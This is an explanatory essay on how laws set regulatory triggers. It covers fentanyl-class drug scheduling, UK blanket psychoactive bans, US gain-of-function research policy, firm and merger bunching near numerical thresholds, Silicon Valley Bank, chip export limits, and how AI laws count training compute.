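In February 2018 the DEA used its emergency power to put a whole class of chemicals into Schedule I temporarily, where before it had named one drug or a handful. The class covers every compound that differs from fentanyl in certain specified ways, which includes thousands of chemicals. Nobody knows what many of them do to people, and that seems to be why the DEA could not list the class permanently by the ordinary route, which requires evidence. The order was meant to last two years, but Congress kept extending it for more than seven, until the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made it permanent.

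For prosecutors this is a big improvement on the analogue law, because a chemist can check a sample against a structural definition and nobody has to argue about similarity. But the definition is still a proxy. The Congressional Research Service reports complaints that it may catch compounds that have no effect and that it misses dangerous opioids not chemically related to fentanyl. Filter's *Trump Signs HALT Fentanyl Act Into Law* adds that some of the compounds it catches are weaker than fentanyl, though supporters of the Act often described them as more dangerous.

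Over-inclusion is a serious matter here because the Act extends mandatory minimum prison sentences to offences involving large enough quantities of these compounds. If a compound turns out to be harmless, the DEA can remove it from the list only through its usual procedure, which is slow. Several rival bills would have created a faster one, and one of them, the SAFE Act, would also have let courts resentence people convicted over a compound that was later removed.

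The HALT Fentanyl Act left the trigger as wide as before but eased the rules for researchers, one group that the trigger should not have caught. Handling a Schedule I drug for research normally requires a special registration, so a wide class can hold up work on antidotes or new painkillers. The Act lets scientists who are already studying a compound continue when it enters Schedule I if they apply for registration within 90 days. Scientists with certain federal funding or approval can notify the DEA instead of filing a full application, and those who already hold a registration for Schedule I or II drugs can start within 30 days. Ropes & Gray's *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025) notes that many of these changes apply to research on every Schedule I drug.

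It is less clear whether class-wide bans reduce harm. The EUDA credits legal controls in Europe and in source countries with helping to reduce the number of new substances that appear each year, particularly fentanyl derivatives and synthetic cannabinoids. After China banned synthetic cannabinoids as a class in 2021, supply to Europe fell and the leading products became much scarcer. But there are signs that production then moved to Europe. In 2024 the Dutch authorities seized over 107 kilograms of powder of one of those products.

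In Europe's opioid market, a chemically different family called nitazenes has largely replaced fentanyl derivatives since 2019. China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025, and the EUDA thinks the recent rise in reports of orphines, another family, is probably a result. This evidence is suggestive at best, because seizures depend on where police look and which drugs laboratories can recognise. Still, it is consistent with the idea that banning a family works quite well against that family but encourages manufacturers to try the next one. Buyers may be worse off after the switch, because doctors know less about the replacement.

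A definition based on effects would be harder to get around. A 2019 bill would have put all "mu opioid receptor agonists", meaning drugs that act on the body as morphine does, into Schedule I. That should cover fentanyl derivatives, nitazenes and orphines. But it also covers many of the painkillers in hospital pharmacies, so such a law needs exceptions, and someone has to test each new compound to find out whether it meets the definition.

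### Banning everything psychoactive

The United Kingdom went further with its Psychoactive Substances Act 2016. Roughly speaking, the Act makes it an offence to supply any substance for its psychoactive effect unless the substance is exempt. Parliament exempted alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines, and left drugs that were already illegal under the older law. The government therefore has to list acceptable substances instead of dangerous ones.

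The Home Office's 2018 review of the Act found that open sale had largely ended, with more than 300 shops having closed or stopped selling these products. In the official household survey for England and Wales, the share of people aged 16 to 24 who had used a new psychoactive substance in the past year fell from 2.6% in 2015/16 to 1.2% in 2016/17. Among all adults under 60, it fell from 0.7% to 0.4%. Much of the remaining supply moved to street dealers. There was less sign of improvement among homeless people, some of whom used synthetic cannabinoids heavily and whom a household survey does not reach. The Home Office had no comparable country without the Act to measure against, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

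The result for shops is still convincing. Shops depend on their goods being legal, and they had survived by selling drugs that had not yet been listed. Street dealers never needed that gap, and nitazenes show that deaths can rise even after the law has closed it. Selling any nitazene as a drug has been illegal in the UK since 2016, under the blanket Act if no other law named it. Yet Reuters reported in June 2026 that nitazenes were linked to 195 deaths in England and Wales in 2024, nearly four times as many as the year before.

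The blanket definition also produced borderline cases. The government's drug advisers concluded in 2016 that "poppers", a class of inhaled chemicals, fell outside the Act because they do not act directly on the brain. In 2017 some prosecutions over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed because it is also a medicine. The Court of Appeal then ruled that the exemption for medicines did not cover canisters sold for fun. Both disputes were about the meaning of "psychoactive" and "medicine", words that would not have needed defining in a list of named drugs.

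### From 15 agents to any agent

US oversight of risky biological research also began with a list, and it has since moved further from naming specific items than US drug law has. The policies cover "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research whose results could also help someone do serious harm. The White House's *Strengthening Safety and Security across the U.S. Life Sciences Research Enterprise* describes a 2012 policy that covered 15 named agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. A 2014 companion policy gave research institutions their own duties.

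According to a presentation by the NIH, the main US funder of medical research, work got the extra oversight only if it involved one of the 15 agents, aimed to produce one of the seven effects, and met the general definition of research of concern. An alarming experiment on any other agent therefore fell outside the policy.

In 2023 a federal advisory board reported that this framework covered only a small fraction of life sciences research, according to CIDRAP's *Biosecurity advisers endorse tighter pathogen research reviews and recommendations*. Most life sciences research is harmless and a good trigger should leave it alone, so the small fraction is not in itself a serious flaw. The board's more significant criticism was that a separate policy, on pathogens that might cause a pandemic, focused its definitions too much on "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent ones. ASBMB, a society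 of biochemists, summarised the board's proposals as going beyond the 15 agents and also covering pathogens that are only moderately transmissible or virulent.

The government adopted part of this in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the new policy would put more experiments through special review, but fewer than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists would have. The policy still relied partly on lists of agents, but the lists were longer. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's policy, gave the new one an A minus and called it much clearer than the old guidance.

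The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, by early September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. They issued the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. In the meantime, the order's own broad definition of "dangerous gain-of-function research" applied. Within two days of the order, the NIH announced that it would not consider new grants for research that met the definition, as Reason (2025) reported, and agencies also paused existing projects.

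The United States Government (2026) describes the new policy as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. Set beside the 2014 test, it looks like this:

| | 2014 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 15 named agents and toxins | Any biological agent |
| Experiments | Seven listed effects | Seven listed outcomes, almost the same |
| Seriousness | Meets the definition of research of concern | Could have "significant negative societal consequences" |
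| Result | Extra oversight | No federal funding, or outside review if the outcome is only a possibility |

The description of the experiments has hardly changed, but the list of agents is gone. That list used to settle most cases before anybody had to think about consequences. Now a great deal depends on the phrase "significant negative societal consequences". The policy gives examples, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. A project has the "potential" for a listed outcome if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would think it technically possible and highly unlikely. Reasonable scientists will disagree about where that line falls. The difference between a "substantial risk" of an outcome and a mere potential for it matters even more, because it separates banned work from work that an independent body may approve.

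ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the policy as a simplification that replaces several complex and subjective standards with a single clear one. Lipsitch is less sure. The Society of Environmental Journalists quotes him as saying that the ways of implementing it ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive". His view deserves some weight because he wants strict controls and liked the more specific 2024 version, so he is not simply objecting to regulation.

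Researchers have reason to be cautious when they guess whether their work counts as dangerous, because if they fail to recognise and report dangerous work, they can lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the halted work was on antibodies. The pauses don't establish that the projects are dangerous, and some may resume, but a list of pandemic threats would be unlikely to have covered so much tuberculosis research.

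One strength of the policy is its broad screening. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), institutions with federal life sciences funding must check all their proposed and ongoing life sciences research, not only the projects they already think are risky. The independent body may also audit up to 25% of researchers' declarations that their work is not covered. Few regimes have such a direct check on recall, the share of covered research that is identified.

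The policy has two gaps that no definition of risk can close. The ban works through federal funding, so privately funded research can escape it. Jones Day (2026) notes that the government itself acknowledges it would need a new law to cover everyone in the US. The policy also does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. The pause on potentially dangerous research continues until the guidance and the review body are both in place.

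### Naming things or describing what they do

A law written in terms of harm, rather than a list, requires someone to predict the harm. In 2010 the US National Research Council considered whether regulators could identify dangerous agents from their genetic sequences instead of relying on a list of names. Its report, *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents*, concluded that science could not reliably predict what an organism would do from its sequence alone. It suggested using sequences to clarify which organisms belong with an agent already on the list. Prediction has improved considerably since then, but a legal test needs predictions that hold up when a company or a university disputes them.

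Descriptions of function also depend heavily on guidance, which tends to be late. With a list, even one with gaps, people at least know what to do about the items on it. The federal standard for screening orders of synthetic DNA was due to replace resemblance with function as its criterion on 13 October 2026. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that eleven days before that date, the government had not issued the guidance companies needed to apply the standard.

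A law can combine a definition with a list. The 2025 fentanyl law lets the Attorney General publish a list of compounds that fit its definition, but a compound missing from the list is still illegal if it fits. People who find their compound on the list know it is covered, and only the others have to apply the definition themselves. *Request for Comment* (NIH, 2026) proposes something similar for laboratory safety. The rules would cover all biohazards, with less paperwork for low-risk work, and the existing classification of agents by risk would move into supporting materials, which officials can presumably update more easily than the policy itself.

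The more important decision may be how to treat a case that nobody has classified yet. A list of names leaves it unrestricted until somebody adds it, whereas a blanket or functional rule may restrict it until somebody clears it. For an unfamiliar opioid sold on the street, restriction is the better default, because hardly anyone loses much if the drug proves harmless. Restricting an unfamiliar experiment does much more harm, because most experiments are safe and some lead to treatments. The same question arises for lists of dangerous AI capabilities, which can only include abilities that someone has thought of. A rule that restricts unclassified cases by default should also include a quick way to release the harmless ones, which the fentanyl law lacks.

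## How firms and products behave near a numerical threshold

Every case has some value of the measured quantity, so a numerical threshold does not leave the gaps that sellers of new drugs exploit. But everyone knows the number, so a company that wants to avoid the regulation can aim to finish just below the threshold. If enough companies do this, an unusual number of cases collects there, which economists call bunching.

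Bunching can occur because some firms stay smaller than they otherwise would have, or because others grow as planned but report a smaller number. Misreporting calls for better checks, but firms staying smaller is a drawback of the rule even if everyone reports honestly. Cases can also grow past a fixed threshold for reasons unrelated to the rule. This doesn't cause bunching, but it can change which cases the trigger catches just as much as bunching does.

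### Counting the cases that moved

To measure bunching, a researcher first estimates how many cases there would be at each size without the rule. The usual method is to fit a smooth curve to the data well away from the line and extend it across the gap. The researcher then picks a window just below the line and adds up the differences:

excess = sum over the window of (observed cases − expected cases).

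Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule applies to firms with 50 or more employees:

| Employees | Expected firms | Observed firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 108 | 110 | +2 |
| 47 | 105 | 109 | +4 |
| 48 | 102 | 126 | +24 |
| 49 | 100 | 180 | +80 |
| 50 | 98 | 50 | −48 |
| 51 | 96 | 62 | −34 |
| 52 | 94 | 74 | −20 |
| 53 | 92 | 84 | −8 |
| 54 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

There are 110 more firms in the window from 46 to 49 than the 415 expected, an excess of about 27%. There are also 110 fewer firms than expected between 50 and 54, which suggests that the extra firms below the line came from just above it. In real data, the excess and the shortfall rarely match this closely.

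The result depends on how accurately the expected curve is estimated, and round numbers can distort that estimate. *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (Wollmann, 2018) reports 293 deals at exactly $50 million in data on US mergers, but only between five and ten in each of the neighbouring $100,000 bands. People tend to agree on round prices, and legislators tend to choose round thresholds, so a spike near a threshold may not be a response to the law.

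### Forty-nine employees in France

French firms that reach 50 employees must set up a works council with its own budget, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records to estimate what these duties cost. They found a large spike in the number of firms at 49 employees and a sharp drop at 50.

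The expected curve is a power law, in which the number of firms with n employees is proportional to n^−β. Garicano and colleagues estimated β at about 1.8 for French manufacturing, so without the rule there should be only about 4% fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49.

They then modelled the duties as a tax on labour that starts at the 50th employee. Some managers who would have run a firm slightly above the line keep it at 49. More capable managers cross the line and pay, but hire fewer people than they otherwise would. The model therefore predicts a bulge just below the line, a valley just above it, and a lower curve from there on. The drop in the curve does most of the work in the estimate. Beyond the valley, the number of firms of each size falls by the factor

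T = τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ)),

where τ is 1 plus the tax rate and θ measures how quickly a manager's returns diminish as the firm grows. With θ at 0.8, the best fit was a tax of 2.3%. Putting that into the formula gives a T of about 0.91, or roughly 9% fewer firms at every size above about 59 employees.

Garicano and colleagues put the total cost at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Firms that stay at 49 employees account for very little of this. With flexible wages, the output lost because firms are the wrong size is only 0.02% of GDP, and nearly all the rest is what larger firms spend on complying. Whether that spending is wasted depends on what works councils and safety committees achieve, which data on firm size don't measure. The estimated tax rate is 5.9% if θ is 0.5 but 0.7% if θ is 0.9, and the value of θ has to come from other evidence.

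*Size-dependent regulations* (Gourio and Roys, 2014) fits a different model to the same kind of break. The main cost in this model is incurred once, when a firm first crosses the line, and equals about a year's salary for an average employee. The firm also pays a payroll tax of 0.04%. Removing the rule would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3%, and by far less if new firms can enter easily. A spike at 49 is therefore compatible with costs that differ by a factor of ten or more, and the 3.4% figure depends on the model at least as much as on the data.

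A more basic problem is that employers write the number on the tax return themselves. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) recalculated each firm's size from social security records, which list every employee and the dates of each job. The spike at 49 disappeared, even though the paper used the same definition of size as the tax form, an average of the headcounts at the end of each quarter.

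Firms of all sizes often report inaccurate headcounts. Even well below 50 employees, about half report fewer than the social security records imply, and many others report more. But the share that under-report rises from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Under-reporting by one employee jumps among firms that really have 50, under-reporting by two jumps among those with 51, and so on, with visible peaks even for firms more than 20 employees over the threshold. Each of these shortfalls brings the reported number to exactly 49, a pattern that careless counting wouldn't produce.

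Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and doubted that it mattered much. They pointed to heavy fines for lying to the authorities, 2,190 inspectors, and the difficulty of hiding workers who have contracts and pension rights. Askenazy and colleagues reply that employers do declare these workers to the social security system, where errors are expensive. Employers instead get a box wrong on the tax return. That box usually doesn't affect the tax due, so tax inspectors have little reason to check it.

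Most of the duties legally depend on a count of full-time equivalents, not on the number a firm declares on its tax form. A false declaration can still help the firm, according to Askenazy, Breda and colleagues' *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (2022), because the declared figure is often the only one outsiders can see. Commercial websites publish a firm's size bracket, and a union looking for firms that ought to have a works council has no other figure to use. Calculating full-time equivalents requires records of contracts and working hours that only the employer has.

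The behaviour of firms fits this explanation. The share of firms that have a works council, or have at least tried to elect one, jumps from around 25% to 60% when declared size reaches 50. It doesn't jump when the recalculated full-time figure reaches 50, and more than half of firms with about 70 full-time equivalents had not reported holding an election. In effect, the trigger in France is the size employers themselves declare, rather than the measure in the labour code.

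Employees who challenge their employer's headcount can wait a long time for a ruling. In one profit-sharing case, the employer's auditor put the workforce in November 2004 at 49.98, and the works council's auditor put it at 50.31. France's highest civil court accepted the higher figure in June 2017.

Some firms probably do limit hiring to stay below the line. Garicano and colleagues found that firms just below it invest more per worker and that annual hours rise from about 1,650 to 1,710 per worker, as expected if employers were avoiding new hires. But under-reporting could explain part of this. If a firm with 53 workers declares 49, its investment per declared worker looks 8% higher than it is. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms declaring 49 employees grow about as much as those declaring 50 or more, but also that true headcounts change slightly less from year to year just below the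 line. The spike at 49 is probably mostly due to under-reporting, with a modest effect on hiring.

For firms that accept the duties, profit per employee drops from about €6,400 to €5,300 at a declared size of 50, a decrease of about €55,000 for the whole firm. Askenazy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to works councils and profit-sharing, which move money from owners to workers and so aren't obviously a loss to the economy.

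In 2019 France changed its rules so that a firm counts as having crossed the threshold only after five consecutive calendar years at or above it, according to Soulier Avocats' *What are the labor implications of the so called PACTE Law*. The change makes hiring a 50th worker for a busy year much less risky, but does nothing to make firms declare their headcount honestly.

### Mergers below the notification line

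Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the US antitrust agencies and wait before completing it. This gives officials a chance to object in advance, though the Act does not decide which mergers are legal. Early objection matters because a completed merger is hard to undo. For example, the government's challenge to one pipeline company's purchase of its only potential rival lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

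In February 2001 the main threshold rose from $15 million to $50 million. A smaller merger between competitors was still just as illegal if it harmed competition, but nobody had to report it. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, studied what happened to the deals in between. The annual averages for 1994 to 2000 and for 2002 to 2011 were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications, newly exempt deals | 1,732 | 5 |
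| Investigations, newly exempt deals | 160 | 12 |
| Investigations, larger deals | 286 | 250 |
| All newly exempt mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |

Mergers rise and fall with the economy, so the last row is not enough to conclude that the change did not encourage them. Wollmann therefore compared mergers between firms in the same industry with other mergers, because an investigation was a serious risk only for the first group. Among newly exempt deals, the two groups moved together until 2001, after which same-industry mergers pulled well ahead. No such gap opened among larger deals, which still had to be reported.

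Wollmann subtracted one comparison from the other and estimated that the change had led to 324 extra same-industry mergers a year. The firms bought in these mergers had combined revenue of $53 billion over ten years by one method and $60.6 billion by another. The estimate of extra mergers falls to 241 a year without the software industry, and to 235 if the comparison leaves out deals worth over $150 million.

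Most of these firms probably did not adjust anything to fit under the $50 million threshold. Their deals were already small, and became attractive once there was almost no risk of an investigation. A study that looked only for bunching near $50 million would have missed these deals, so a lack of bunching is poor evidence that a threshold has no effect on behaviour.

It is unclear whether the extra mergers did any harm. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objects that the industry codes Wollmann used are often far broader than the markets in which firms compete. For example, two funeral homes at opposite ends of the country share a code but are not rivals. The higher threshold may also have saved companies money and freed officials for more important cases. Wollmann accepts that the results do not show which threshold is best.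 Blocked mergers were too few to show this either, averaging 13 a year before the change and nine after.

Some firms seem to structure their deals to stay below the notification threshold. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, looked at US mergers from 2001 to 2019 and found 28% to 45% more deals than expected just below the threshold. The round-number problem is less serious here, because from 2005 the threshold rose with national income instead of staying at $50 million. They found no such bunching at other deal values, at the following year's threshold, or in industries that never have to notify.

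The Act forbids companies to manipulate a deal's value to avoid notification, but the value of a private firm is partly negotiated. Deals just below the notification threshold more often included "earnouts", later payments that depend on how the business performs and leave some discretion in valuing the deal. They were also more likely to keep the target's chief executive in a job. Such arrangements fall between real adjustment and misreporting, because the official price really is lower but the seller gets part of the difference in another form.

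Kepler and colleagues also offer some evidence of harm. When competitors merged just below the threshold, average gross margins in their industry rose by 1.1 percentage points more than after similar deals just above it. Their evidence on consumer prices is much weaker because it compares only three acquisitions. Reviewing all the suspicious deals would have added 4% to 6% to the number of in-depth investigations, so tailoring looks like a small part of the problem. Wollmann found no bunching in a separate study of kidney dialysis.

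Companies can also withhold a deal's value. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, reports that the parties published no value in about 60% of US mergers from 1994 to 2011, and earlier research had left these out. Many antitrust lawyers warn clients that publicity can draw officials' attention to an exempt merger. Among the undisclosed deals too, same-industry mergers rose relative to others after 2001. Wollmann concluded that earlier estimates had missed more than half of the output affected by exempt mergers between competitors. Raising the reporting threshold had therefore also made mergers below it harder to track.

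### Silicon Valley Bank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets, including stress tests and tougher rules on capital and liquidity. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, was approaching that threshold in 2015 when its chief executive, Greg Becker, urged Congress to raise it. The bank passed $50 billion in 2017. Congress later raised the threshold, and the bank, which benefited from the change, failed five years after it.

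In May 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion. It released banks below $100 billion almost completely and let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to keep for those in between. The Federal Reserve's 2019 rules sorted large banks into four categories. Category IV, the lightest, covered most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion.

Silicon Valley Bank's assets then grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021, as its customers deposited the money they were raising. It entered Category IV in 2021. Because the rules gave banks time to adapt and required stress tests for this category only every other year, its first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024. The bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew over $40 billion, and regulators closed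 the bank the next day.

When the bank failed, it had already crossed the threshold into a tier with lighter duties, some of which had not yet started. Under the 2010 threshold, the stricter standards would have begun to apply several years earlier, when the bank was about a quarter of its final size. Congress raised that threshold, and the bank then grew past the new one faster than the timetable allowed for.

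The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, first blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers and directors for failing to manage basic risks. It also criticised supervisors for underestimating the bank's problems as it grew and for being slow to make it fix the ones they found. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers.

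The review did partly blame the rule changes, concluding that the Federal Reserve's response to the 2018 law had lowered standards, added complexity and encouraged less assertive supervision. It estimated that under the earlier liquidity rule the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% in February 2023. Such a shortfall would have forced a debate about the bank's condition while there was still time to act.

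But according to the review, the old rules' higher requirements might not have prevented the failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient. Stress tests might not have helped much, since the Federal Reserve's main scenarios in 2021 and 2022 assumed very low interest rates, and the bank's trouble came from rising ones. Some of the change in supervision also came from shifts in policy and attitude that Congress had not ordered. The case is good evidence that a threshold needs to allow for very fast growth, but weaker evidence that $50 billion was the right number.

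### Chips designed to meet export limits

A chip designer can set a chip's performance almost to within 1%, which a bank can't easily do with its size. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China, to slow the development of military and other advanced AI there. The main trigger applied to chips that met two conditions. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value processed. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

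Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, had a processing score of 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia took the same approach with the H800, a version of the newer H100. The changes were real, and Nvidia did not misreport anything. Slower connections make it harder to train a model on thousands of chips at once, but engineers can work around some of the loss, and each chip could still calculate as fast as before.

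In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the data rate from the trigger, so that a processing score of 4,800 was enough by itself. It also added "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this, a manufacturer could have split a powerful chip into several small ones that each scored below the limit. Chips with middling scores or densities went into a second tier with lighter controls.

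The new definition covered the A800 and H800, as intended. It also covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that scored about 5,300 and had fallen outside the 2022 test because of its data rate. Nvidia responded with a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which had about 11% fewer processing cores and scored just under 4,800. Gaming cards had reached the limit through ordinary product improvement, and any fixed performance limit will cover more of them over time unless officials raise it or exempt them.

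Nvidia designed the H20 for data centres. It scored about 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the second tier began for chips of its density. That is roughly 15% of the H100's score, so by the rule's own measure the 2023 revision worked very well. But the H20 could read its memory faster than the H100, at about 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. Memory speed often limits how quickly a trained model can produce answers, and the trigger didn't measure it. The H20 was therefore a poor substitute for the H100 in training a large model but a rather good one in running it. How far this defeated the rule depends on which use officials most wanted to restrict.

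In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and extended the requirement to chips that matched the H20's memory or connection speeds. By August it had agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. The government's treatment of the same chip changed with its trade policy.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its presumption against licensing sales of more powerful chips to China. It agreed to consider applications case by case for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, with a score of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800, is well below both limits. Exporters must also meet other conditions, including independent testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China relative to domestic sales.

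The newer test at least measures memory speed, the feature that made the H20 useful, so a designer can no longer make up for a lower processing score with unlimited memory speed. But the chips it covers are far more capable than those the 2022 rule was meant to let through. The H200 has more than three times the processing score of the A100, which already needed an export licence under the 2022 rule.

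## How AI laws define and count training compute

The EU and three US states base their rules for the most advanced models on training compute. Unlike a chip's processing score, this number can't be looked up on a datasheet. The developer has to calculate it, and the result depends on which computations the law counts as training.

| Law | Compute test | Applies from | Company size test |
|---|---|---|---|
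| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP (guidelines only) | 2 August 2025 | None |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | 2 August 2025 | None |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2026 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2027 | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits | Same as California |

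### The EU's three numbers

The AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of the day. Because this is hard to judge in advance, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

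An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems but left those for general-purpose models unchanged, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold and that it had not committed to doing so.

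Providers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as keeping documentation and having a copyright policy. The Act gives no compute figure for this wider group, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give one of 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on a large amount of data. The Commission looked at eight models with between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters. The largest used the least compute because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), while the smallest was trained on 36 trillion. This is a decent argument for counting compute instead of parameters.

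The 10^23 FLOP figure is only an indication that a model is general-purpose, and the guidelines are not binding. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still count as general-purpose if it is good at a wide range of tasks.

The third number applies to companies that modify somebody else's model. Such a company becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original had systemic risk, the Act presumes that the modified model does too. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a company that knows this can use 1.2 × 10^25 before the rule applies,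 nearly four times as much as one that doesn't. Developers who keep their figures secret therefore make the test stricter for companies that modify their models. This hardly matters for now, since the Commission expects few modifications to be large enough for the rule to apply.

### The 10^26 line in the US

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations matters a little because a developer could do some of the arithmetic with whole numbers, and the EU's wording may not cover those operations.

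Every frontier developer must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only a "large" frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue could therefore train a model far above the compute threshold and have only the first two duties.

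New York's legislature originally chose a different trigger. Its 2025 bill required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. It also covered models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a smaller model learns from a larger one (Willkie, 2025). The governor then negotiated changes, and the final version uses California's definition of a covered model (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*) and its $500 million test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The governor signed it on 27 March 2026.

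Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which Mondaq describes as modelled on California's law, with the same two tests. SB 315 also requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit.

The US has no federal compute threshold at present. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump rescinded it. A more recent order sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. It gives no compute figure and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses 10^26 FLOP of training compute as one condition for its safety duties.

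### Two ways to count

A developer can estimate training compute from the design of the model. For each token, running the model forwards takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Running it backwards, to work out how each parameter should change, takes about four more. The total is therefore

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs

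6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula leaves out some operations, such as the extra work of relating distant parts of a long text to each other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the formula with a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model of nearly the same size. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and the detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

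Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, P should include only the active parameters. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 4.5 × 10^24 floating-point operations, less than half the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Counting all the parameters would incorrectly give 9 × 10^25.

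The other method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of its theoretical peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. With 16,000 chips, a peak of 10^15 operations per second, 40% utilisation and 65 days, the result is

16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5,616,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

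This is the same total as before. It is well above the EU threshold, which the model passed on the 19th day of training, and well below the US threshold, which would have taken about six months of training to reach.

The hardware method works for any training technique and doesn't require the developer to reveal the model's design, which is why Erben and colleagues mainly recommend it for regulators. But it can't separate the computation that a law counts from other work on the same chips. It is also easy to use the wrong peak speed, because a chip's peak speed about doubles each time the developer halves the precision of the numbers.

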